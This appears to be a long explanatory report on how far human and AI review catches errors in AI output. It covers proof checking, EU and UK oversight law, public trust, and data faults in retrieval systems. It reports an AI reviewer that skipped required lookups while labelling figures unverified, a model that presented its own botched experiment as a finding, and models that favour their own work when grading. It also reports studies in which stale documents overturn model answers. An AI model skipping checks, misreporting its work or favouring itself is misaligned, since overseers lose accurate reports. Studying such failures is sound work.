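1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had examined it closely.
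2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including some that outside programmers had written in other languages.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker finished checking the full proof in under 28 minutes.

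People were still essential for the first item, because a computer can't check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. A valid proof of the wrong statement would be worthless, but a proof checker would still accept it. For example, it would accept a proof that every number that is both even and odd is prime, which is true only because no such number exists.

Small details can matter. Alpöge's release also proves a more general version of the hypothesis, using some of its own definitions. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statements clause by clause and shows that, in two places, replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" would make the statement false. But a person has only twenty-odd lines to examine and can give them far more attention than anyone could give 17 million.

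This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a person must read an AI's output before anyone can rely on it. It applies only where people can state exactly what a correct answer is. They can do that for a theorem and for some software, but not for a sympathetic reply to a worried parent.

### What software tests leave out

Most programmers check code with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Tests can miss errors in cases nobody thought to include, whereas a proof covers every case its statement describes.

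Australia's Robodebt calculation averaged people's earnings over the year. That gives the right answer for someone with steady earnings, so a test using such a person would have passed, and a thousand more like it would have added no useful evidence. A test using someone who worked for only half the year would have exposed the fault.

If the same agent writes both the code and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can affect both. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that people could stop reading code altogether if they took full responsibility for the tests and made sure the specification captured exactly what the designer wanted. People would then apply their judgement earlier, when there is less to read, but meeting those conditions would be demanding.

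### When an AI does the reviewing

When an AI's work has no formal proof or adequate test, an organisation can ask a second AI to review it. Lijo tested one such reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on short briefs containing nine financial figures from three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up any figure in the original filings, and its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost.

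In one comparison, 12 of 40 briefs were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer checked thoroughly and missed no errors. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the briefs and missed nine of the 12 errors. By the time estimates in the instructions, it saved 21 minutes per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work.

The reviewer corrected every error whose source it looked up, so all its failures came from skipped lookups. Warning it to treat the stated error rate as unverified didn't help much. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the figure as unverified but checked nothing. Requiring all nine lookups, however the reviewer assesses the draft, would be a more promising remedy.

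The experiment covered one model and one narrow task, and it provides no direct evidence about people. Lijo also found that the review can be unnecessary. The AI that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, and adding the reviewer cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the brief alone.

### Tasks that still need human judgement

Lijo's reviewer could look up the right answer, but that isn't possible for much professional work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got one attempt per task and roughly the information a new employee would get.

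The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and they did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one example from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra presented this as an important finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who checked only whether the report matched the data would have found nothing wrong.

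Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. An AI reviewing such work would have to judge its quality fairly, and more capable models may be no better at this. In a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, described in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own work and could increase it. A model with this preference may approve its own work when it should send it back.

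Epoch's tests are small and reflect one organisation's standards. The set of tasks that need a person is also shrinking. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. On this evidence, designing an informative experiment, interpreting a surprising result and deciding what to leave out of a chart still need human judgement. Human judgement is also still needed to decide what a theorem should state, what a test should check and what instructions an agent should receive.

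The case for human judgement of an agent's action depends on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could reverse it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment suggests that this will work poorly if the important request arrives among dozens of routine ones. Reviewers might do much better if they saw only a few requests, each with the plan and its likely consequences, but Anthropic didn't test that.

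## Responsibility and public trust

Organisations often have a person check an AI system's output because the law requires it or the public expects it. The check can satisfy a legal duty, or make people more willing to accept a decision, even if the person corrects few errors.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets out human oversight duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sifts job applications. They fall mainly on the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate,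 the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware that people tend to over-rely on AI outputs
- interpret the outputs correctly
- ignore, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely

Deployers must assign competent people to human oversight and tell those affected about their use of AI, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, software that rejects CVs counts as high-risk whether or not a person takes part in the decision, so an employer can't escape the rules by having a recruiter check every rejection.

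Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check helps less if the same lookalikes fool both people. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

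Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. On over-reliance, it requires only that overseers can stay aware of the problem. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on evaluating AI output still did much worse when the AI's recommendations contained errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how much time a reviewer has for each case.

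In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates. "Older" systems in the table are those already on the market or in use when the rules for their type begin.

| System | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
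| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only if their design changes significantly after the rules begin |

A recruitment tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay outside Article 14 for years if its provider does not change its design significantly.

### Decisions made by a machine alone

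Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers automated decisions, applies to credit scores from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It decided that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. Verfassungsblog (2023) adds that the court relied on a finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

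So a lender probably can't avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who nearly always follows the score. But near-total agreement doesn't prove that the employee isn't exercising judgment, because if an AI is right 98% of the time, even a perfect reviewer changes only 2% of its outputs. A court would need other evidence, such as how long the employee spent on each case and whether they had information that the AI lacked.

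Article 22 may still change. The European Commission proposed weakening it as part of a wider reform, but an early compromise draft from the member states dropped the idea, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The member states agreed their position on the reform on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that negotiations were still to come (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

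### What counts as meaningful involvement in the UK

The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose changes took full effect on 5 February 2026, an organisation can generally let a machine make a significant decision alone if it tells people about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and get a human to intervene. The data protection regulator, the ICO, describes this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. A screening programme that let AI clear mammograms without a radiologist, as the Spanish programme did, would probably have to meet them.

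The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It doesn't define the phrase, although ministers can make regulations about which cases qualify. In draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator proposes that the person should:

- review the decision before it takes effect, considering the relevant data
- have the discretion and authority to change it
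- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks

An HR manager who reviews the data from a clocking-in system before warning an employee about lateness would count as meaningfully involved, but someone who only designed the system or typed in the data would not. The ICO's consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

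LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's local authorities, points out that human review has two roles in these rules. Review before a decision determines whether the decision is solely automated, and the organisation may also owe the person affected a review. This creates an odd incentive, because if a council officer's brief look at each case counts as meaningful, the people affected lose the Act's specific right to have a human intervene afterwards. They may still have rights under other laws, as LOTI notes, but the brief look could replace a more useful review.

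Under the ICO's draft, spot checks also do not count as meaningful involvement, because some decisions would get no check. That is a sensible reading of the law, but it can conflict with catching the most errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a council has 50 hours of staff time to review 1,000 benefit decisions, 100 of them wrong. If reviewers spend three minutes on each decision and catch 20% of the errors, they correct 20 decisions. If they instead spend 15 minutes on each of the 200 riskiest cases, which contain 70 of the errors, and catch 60% of those, they correct 42, but the other 800 decisions would be solely automated. The council could still choose the second plan if it offered the safeguards and met any stricter conditions for sensitive data.

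None of these rules requires an organisation to show that its reviewers catch errors. Yorke compared 37 UK and EU documents on checking AI in public services. Both the UK and the EU expected testing and oversight, but left public bodies and providers to make important choices about what to measure and what result would be good enough. An organisation can therefore meet the expectation of oversight without knowing what share of errors its reviewers catch.

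### Whether oversight rules excuse flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that these policies can do harm. He examined 41 of them and argues that they assume people can recognise and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which people mostly cannot do. The policies then give agencies a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who will check it, and both the agency and the vendor can avoid responsibility when the algorithm causes harm.

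Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then get to review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

The evidence supports much of the first step. The European Commission's own experiment found that a discriminatory AI shifted professionals' choices. Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. But people did improve on the AI at classifying birds, so concluding that people can't oversee AI in general goes too far. Green's proposal doesn't depend on that conclusion. If the value of human oversight varies this much between tasks, it makes sense to ask an agency for evidence about the specific task it plans to use AI for.

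The second step is harder to test, because researchers would need to know which systems agencies would have rejected if nobody had promised a human check. Some agencies adopt bad systems even without that promise, as Australia did when it removed human investigation in Robodebt.

Waiting for evidence can also harm people when the existing process is bad. Suppose officials working alone wrongly refuse 20% of claims, and officials checking an AI would wrongly refuse 10%. An agency that spends a year proving this leaves people with the worse process in the meantime. It can shorten the delay by testing reviewers on past claims for which it has since established the right answer, which also avoids experimenting on people who need the money.

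### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

Involving a person could be worthwhile even if it never raised average accuracy. A person can hear an appeal and consider facts that aren't in the file, and the people affected can hold them to account for the decision. Someone who has lost a benefit may reasonably want an official to listen and give reasons, even if the official upholds the computer's decision.

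Appeals also avoid some of the problems that make routine checking difficult. The person appealing has a strong reason to look for mistakes and may have information the AI lacked, such as when they lost their job. Errors are also likely to be more common among appealed decisions. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly. If 60% of the people it wrongly refused appeal, along with 5% of the others, the reviewer sees about 78 cases, of which 30 (38%) are wrong. With errors this common, the low-prevalence effect should be weaker than in routine checking.

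Appeals also miss some errors. In this example, 20 of the wrongly refused people never appeal, and they may be the ones who are too ill or too frightened of officials to try. People are also unlikely to appeal against a mistake in their own favour. An agency therefore still needs a way to look for errors that nobody reports.

The evidence is mixed on whether people improve decisions by considering facts outside the record. Patient histories made radiologists somewhat more accurate, but most of the bail judges seem to have made poor use of information the algorithm lacked. A right to present new facts is therefore useful only to the extent that the reviewer can judge them well.

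These reasons justify having someone to hear appeals and someone to answer for the system, but they are weaker reasons for making a clerk approve every output. An agency can hold the senior official who chose the system accountable without having a clerk read every letter, and that official has more power to fix a recurring fault than a clerk does. This is compatible with Green's proposal, which would require the agency to justify its choice of system before using it.

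### Blaming someone who had little control

Holding the wrong person accountable for a harm can protect those who could have prevented it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had only limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker.

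In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. US safety investigators found that the system had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking whenever its own system was driving.

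Investigators found that Vasquez, the driver, had been looking at a phone and could probably have avoided the crash by watching the road. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent. People's attention tends to fade when they watch a car that nearly always drives correctly. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

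Responsibility is fairer when it matches what the person could realistically have done. Peter LoDuca, who signed the court filing that cited invented cases, could have looked up the citations in less than half an hour, so it was reasonable to fine him. It would be much less reasonable to discipline a clerk for repeating an error from an outdated briefing pack that another team maintains. Article 14's power to override or stop a system gives overseers some control, but it could also make them easier to blame. If a manager expects 200 approvals a day, an overseer who had the power to stop the system may not have had time to discover that they should.

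### Whether a human check raises trust

People do seem to regard AI decisions as fairer when a human is involved. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, had participants read short descriptions of government decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. They compared four arrangements:

1. A human decides without a machine.
2. A human decides with a machine's predictions and is heavily involved.
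3. A human decides with a machine's predictions but is only slightly involved.
4. A machine decides alone.

Participants rated the second arrangement as the fairest and the fourth as the least fair. Their beliefs about each arrangement's accuracy explained part of the difference. People trusted human involvement partly because they expected it to reduce errors, but that expectation is often wrong when the AI is better at the task than the human.

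Waldman and Martin (2022), in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, tested how the perceived legitimacy of algorithmic decisions varied with the type of decision, the data the algorithm used, the errors it made and whether a human oversaw it. Human oversight made decisions seem more legitimate even when they were likely to contain significant errors. It helped most for important decisions, such as those about parole, policing and health care. Human oversight may therefore reassure the public most in the decisions where ineffective oversight would do the most damage.

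Both experiments asked people about imaginary decisions. Someone who has lost a benefit may care more about whether the decision was right than about who made it. But the results show that the presence of a human can affect trust even without evidence that the human catches errors.

Surveys find a similar demand for human involvement. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, published a survey of about 3,500 UK residents. Roughly two-thirds said that procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with the technology, and even more said the same of laws and regulations. An appeal lets people challenge a decision after it has been made, so an organisation that only has someone approve every output in advance may not be giving people what they asked for.

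Users can want more checks on a tool and still trust its output without them. *Usable Is Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, September 2026) describes a study of CoSLR, an AI tool that searches for research papers and drafts a review of them. CoSLR requires the user to approve the search strategy, the selection of papers and the final report. The 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried it for about 15 minutes, then rated how much they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking".

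The average was 3.02 out of 5. Nineteen people (30%) gave a rating of 1 or 2, and 22 (35%) gave a 4 or 5. Yet about 70% of participants said they would prefer more options to intervene manually. People who expected the tool to save more time also tended to trust its unchecked output more (correlation 0.30), perhaps because both answers reflected general enthusiasm for AI.

The study by Islam and colleagues shows that many people can report high trust in unchecked output right after using a tool that made them approve its work, although some participants may have taken "additional" checking to mean checking beyond the three required approvals. It can't show that the approval steps raised trust, because everyone used the same version of the tool. It also can't show whether the trust was justified, because the researchers didn't measure how accurate the summaries were or watch whether people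 checked them.

A user can pass each of CoSLR's approval steps with a single confirmation. Islam and colleagues suggest requiring more effort where an error would do the most harm, for example by making the user open a cited paper or compare specific claims with it. They cite Buçinca and colleagues, who found that designs that forced people to think before accepting an AI's answer reduced over-reliance, but people liked them less. A company that chooses its review process by user preference may therefore choose one that catches fewer errors.

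### How a weak check can increase harm

A visible but weak check can miss errors and also stop other people from looking for them. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 letters and 100 contain an error. If recipients aren't told that the letters were checked, they verify the important details themselves and find 40% of the errors, so the other 60 do harm.

Now suppose a clerk skims each letter, catches 10% of the errors and introduces none, and the office prints "checked by a member of staff" at the bottom. Ninety wrong letters still go out. If the label reassures recipients so much that they now discover only 10% of those errors, 81 do harm, and the public is worse off even though the letters are slightly more accurate.

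With these numbers, the clerk would have to catch more than a third of the errors to make up for the recipients' lost vigilance:

(1 − d) × 0.9 < 0.6, so d > 33%

An office could test how much a label reduces people's own checking by adding it to a random half of its letters. It could also replace the label with something more informative, such as the share of reviewed letters that an independent audit found to be wrong. Recipients could then use that figure to decide whether to check the deadline.

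## How faults in data get past a reviewer

Some errors get past even the most careful reviewer, because the reviewer checks the AI's answer against the same faulty record that the AI used. Suppose a company cuts its meal allowance for business trips from $75 a day to $60 in January. The finance team posts the new policy on the intranet, but nobody removes the old one from the folder that the company's AI assistant searches. In March, an employee asks how much they can claim:

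1. The assistant searches the folder and finds the old policy.
2. It answers "$75 a day", quotes the policy accurately and links to the file.
3. The reviewer opens the link, finds the same sentence and approves the answer.

Reading the file more slowly, or having a second person read it, wouldn't have helped. Even careful reviewers almost never catch such errors. A reviewer may happen to remember the change or wonder about the date on the document, but a company can't count on either.

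A reviewer who relies on the old file can also change a correct answer to a wrong one. If the assistant had found the new policy and answered "$60", a reviewer who checked the old policy would have changed the answer to $75.

### Correcting the files or improving the review

Suppose 1,000 answers contain 50 errors, 20 of them from outdated files. A reviewer who catches 70% of the other 30 misses nine, which leaves 29 errors in total. If the company corrects the files first, only the nine remain. Leaving aside false corrections, the calculation is:

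remaining errors = errors from the files + (1 − d) × other errors

Here d is the catch rate for the other errors only. The reviewer's overall catch rate is 21 out of 50, or 42%. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 20 errors uncaught.

The result reverses when the AI itself makes most of the errors. The table compares the first case with one where only five of the 50 errors come from the files.

| Errors left per 1,000 answers | 20 errors from files | 5 errors from files |
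|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches 70% of the other errors | 29 | 18.5 |
| Same reviewer, but with corrected files | 9 | 13.5 |
| Same files, but the reviewer catches 90% of the other errors | 23 | 9.5 |

With these catch rates, correcting the files removes more errors than improving the review if more than about eight of the 50 come from the files. A company can estimate that share by taking a sample of wrong answers and asking the teams that wrote the policies whether the files behind those answers were right. Deleting one old policy is easy, but going through thousands of files may cost more than training the reviewers.

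### What outdated documents do to an AI's answers

The assistant in the example uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and passes the relevant text to a language model, which writes the answer. One reason to use it is that a model's training data goes out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested what happens when the documents are out of date instead. They collected 317 questions in medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers had changed, then counted how often a model that had answered correctly on its own got the answer wrong after seeing one outdated document.

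When not told to trust the document, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its right answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. When told to follow the document even if it conflicted with what they had learned, they abandoned 66% and 75%. Each figure comes from only about 50 questions, but the increase is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, also abandoned 74 of its 83 right medical answers.

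Telling an assistant to answer only from an organisation's files may well reduce invented answers, but it probably also makes the assistant more likely to repeat outdated information in those files. An outdated file could do even more damage when it covers a company's internal rules, because the model usually has no correct answer of its own to use instead.

Adding the current document doesn't fully solve the problem if the old one stays. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models on questions about facts that had changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia. When models were given outdated passages alongside current ones, their performance fell by at least 20%, even though the documents carried modification dates and the models were instructed to prefer the latest information. Models did worse with only outdated passages than with no relevant ones, because they gave confident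 wrong answers instead of replying that they didn't know. These models were much weaker than the best available in late 2026, so the size of the effect may have changed.

Stating when a rule expired helps models answer correctly much more than dating the document does. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of their cases and changed only the supposed date of the question. The models' answers changed little. When the text also stated when the old rule had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model gave the right answer for both dates in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in at least 47. Smaller models improved less.

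An expiry date would probably help the human reviewer as well as the AI. If the old travel policy had "valid until 31 December" at the top, the reviewer who opened it in March would have had a good reason to reject the answer. But somebody has to add the date when the rule changes.

Software that simply favours newer documents is less reliable. Ahmed and colleagues found that this approach reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but helped little when dates were missing. Wrong dates could make the software favour the outdated document. The newest text may also have no authority. The test set in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes workplace chat messages that are newer than the official policy but wrong.

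### Documents that contradict each other

A reviewer who opens only the file that the AI cited won't discover that another file contradicts it. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines two clauses as contradictory if some situation falls under both and nobody could comply with both. Under this definition, a generous leave policy for lecturers and a stricter one for temporary staff don't contradict each other, because no employee is in both groups.

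Checking every pair of clauses by hand is impractical, because n clauses make n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs. One local government collection that Sami and colleagues used has 1,755 clauses, or about 1.5 million pairs. At ten seconds a pair, one person would need more than two years of full-time work.

The software first searches for clauses on similar topics, which reduces the number of pairs to about 31,000. A language model screens these and then rereads the suspicious ones with the surrounding text, because policies often state a rule in one clause and the exception in the next. Including the surrounding text cut false alarms from 29 to 5 in one comparison.

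The researchers wrote the contradictions in their two main test collections themselves, and real ones may be harder to find. But the software also found five real contradictions in unaltered documents, three in a university's regulations and two in a US federal agency's personnel policies. The researchers confirmed all five by hand. Without a full list of the real contradictions, they can't tell how many the software missed.

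A company can also check each document when someone files it. The system in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) blocks new text that conflicts with what is already in the collection. If a conflict appears only while the AI is writing an answer, the system flags it but doesn't stop the answer. Blocking could backfire if nobody promptly decides which text is right, because the new text may be the correction. In the travel example, blocking could have kept out the new $60 policy and left the old one in place.

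### Other faults and their controls

Reviewers can miss other faults for different reasons:

| Fault | Why a reviewer may miss it | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in training or test data | The test counts the AI's wrong answer as right | A second person labels a sample without seeing the first label |
| Groups missing from the data | Each output looks normal on its own | Separate error rates for each group |
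| Unknown origin | Copies of a false claim seem to confirm it | A record of where each document came from |
| Excessive access rights | The answer is accurate, but the recipient shouldn't see it | Searches limited to files the person asking may open |
| Change in incoming data | Each new case looks plausible | Regular comparison of new cases with old ones |

A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "cancer" for a mammogram. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets. The same year, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues reported on interviews with 53 people who worked on AI for areas such as health and lending. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early fault in the data caused problems later.

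Wrong labels also make it harder to measure errors. All eight of Yorke's AI set-ups disagreed with the human coders on 191 parliamentary questions. The AI may have made the same mistake every time, or some of the human labels may have been wrong. Someone would have to reread the questions to find out.

An overall error rate can hide a higher rate in a group that the data barely covers. Suppose an office tests its AI on 1,000 letters, 20 of them from parents who teach their children at home. The AI gets six of those wrong and 20 of the other 980. Its overall error rate is 2.6%, but its rate for the home-teaching parents is 30%. Twenty letters are too few to measure that rate well, since the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. The office would need to collect more letters from this group, however carefully its reviewers check each one.

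Recording a document's origin helps because a reviewer can mistake repetition for confirmation. The false McKinsey citation in EY's report on loyalty programmes had appeared on another website six months earlier, so a reviewer who searched for the title might have found it there and stopped looking. With a provenance record, the reviewer could trace the citation to the original document or discover that nobody had ever seen one.

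Access rights are a problem even when every file is correct. An AI assistant that can search all of a company's folders might quote a confidential salary review to a colleague. A reviewer with permission to read that file might check the quotation, find it accurate and approve it. AEPD, the Spanish data protection authority, argues that if a dataset isn't good enough for developing an AI system, organisations can justify accessing it only as far as strictly necessary to assess its quality.

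### Keeping the files right

In the travel example, the finance team should name one person responsible for both the travel policy and the copy that the assistant searches. When the allowance changes, that person updates both on the same day. Otherwise, the finance team and the IT department may each assume that the other removes old files.

The owner should version the policy, which means keeping both the old and new policies with the dates between which each applies. An employee who claims in March for a trip in December may still be entitled to $75 under the old one. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that answer questions about workplace records, also keeps superseded records, because some of its questions are about an earlier version.

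A lineage record links each answer to the document version it used, and that version to its source. If finance discovers the mistake in April, it can list every answer since January that relied on the old policy and write to the people who received them. Without the record, finance can fix the file but can't easily find the employees who have already claimed too much.

Such records are easy to lose. Yorke's raw AI outputs disappeared when someone deleted the cloud environment that stored them, although the labels for eight set-ups survived. Yorke also used the provider's general name for the model instead of a dated version. When the experiment was repeated five months later, nobody could separate the effect of changing the set-up from that of any change over time.

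Quality thresholds determine which files the assistant may use. The company could exclude any policy that has no owner, no start date or an overdue review, and have the assistant pass a question to a person when no acceptable file remains. It should also count the files and questions it excludes, because leaving out difficult cases can make quality seem to improve. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight set-ups agreed, the default set-up's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed.

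Monitoring has to continue after the files are in order, because conditions change. Google's mammography system needed a new threshold when it moved from old scans to current ones. A rise in the error rate can take a long time to detect. To detect a rise from 2% to 4% reliably, a company would have to audit roughly 1,100 answers before the change and 1,100 after it. It may get an earlier warning by watching for a sudden increase in questions about a new rule or in searches that find no suitable file.

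### What Article 10 and ISO/IEC 5259 require

The data requirements for high-risk AI systems in Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will apply from the same dates as the Act's human oversight duties. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers must manage the data they use to train, validate and test a system. They must examine where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, what it is supposed to measure, what gaps it has and whether it could lead to discrimination. The data must suit the system's purpose, represent the people it will affect well enough, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* applies the same standard to labels. If a system involves no training, the requirements cover only its test data.

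Article 10 doesn't mention the documents that a finished system searches. A recruitment tool could therefore meet the article's requirements and still reject applicants because of an outdated list of qualifications in the employer's files. Other parts of the Act might cover that fault, but a company that treats Article 10 as a complete checklist could easily overlook it.

Checking which groups are missing from a dataset can require sensitive information, such as people's ethnicity or health. The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such information to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, the EU extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems, but only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

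ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of voluntary international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 1 (ISO, 2024) defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own requirements for a specified context. The old travel policy is therefore good data for a question about December but bad data for one about March. The other main parts cover measures of quality (Part 2), requirements for managing it (Part 3), processes for training and evaluation data, including labelling (Part 4), and governance by senior leaders (Part 5).

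Part 3 doesn't prescribe detailed methods or measurements, and ISO (2025) describes Part 5 as defining the "why" and "who", not the "how". This lets very different organisations use the standards, but following them therefore doesn't guarantee a particular error rate. In the final draft of Part 5, ISO (2024) defines a data owner as an organisation and a data steward as a role responsible for making sure data work follows the rules, so a company still has to decide which employee will update the travel policy.

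### Decisions about data that need a person

Correcting the files doesn't remove the need for human judgement, because software can flag two conflicting policies but can't decide which one the company wants to apply. Even recognising a conflict can be difficult. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) had people judge whether search results complemented or contradicted each other by asking whether the same person could plausibly agree with all of them. People also have to decide which groups to test separately and how many errors are acceptable.

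These decisions are a better use of an expert's time than checking quotations one by one. An expert who settles which travel policy applies can prevent every later error the conflict would have caused. A mistake in one of these decisions also spreads further, so a second person should check important changes against evidence from outside the file.

### Using reviewers' corrections to repair the data

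Reviewers can help repair the data if the company records why they changed an answer. Suppose a reviewer remembers the new allowance and changes $75 to $60. If the reviewer does nothing else, the assistant may give the next employee the same wrong answer. A useful record would contain the question, both answers, the version of the file and the reason for the change. The record should go to the file's owner if the file is wrong, or to the team that maintains the assistant if the AI misread a correct file. After the repair, someone should ask the assistant the original question again to check that the answer has changed.

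The owner has to confirm each correction before the company adds it to the data. When an AI is rarely wrong, most of a reviewer's changes may replace right answers with wrong ones, as in the earlier example of an AI with a 2% error rate. Using those changes as new labels or policy text would add errors to the data, and later reviewers would then check answers against those errors.

Corrections will also rarely reveal faults that reviewers can't see. If every reviewer checks the $75 answer against the old policy, nobody corrects it and the log contains no sign of a problem. The first warning may come when the finance team rejects an employee's claim for $75 a day. Finance staff and employees therefore need a way to report such cases to the owner of the file, as well as to whoever handles the claim.

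## Why AI projects stay pilots and what data governance changes

People who sell data software or advice often justify the cost of keeping files correct by pointing out how many AI projects never get past a trial. The statistics they cite use different definitions of failure, and some have little evidence behind them. If bad data were the main reason projects stall, data governance would matter for getting any use out of AI, as well as for preventing errors.

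### Where "95% of AI pilots fail" comes from

The best-known figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab. According to Fortune (2025), which helped spread the figure, about 5% of AI pilots achieve "rapid revenue acceleration" and most of the rest have little or no measurable effect on profit. Fortune said the report was based on 150 interviews, a survey of 350 employees and 300 public AI projects. The report itself gives smaller numbers for the interviews and survey, with people at 52 organisations interviewed and 153 senior leaders surveyed.

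NANDA also defined success differently. It counted a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. For task-specific AI tools, 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had succeeded. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, which puts the failure rate at 75% at most. Most of the "95%" had never run a pilot. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with 50% of organisations piloting them and 40% succeeding.

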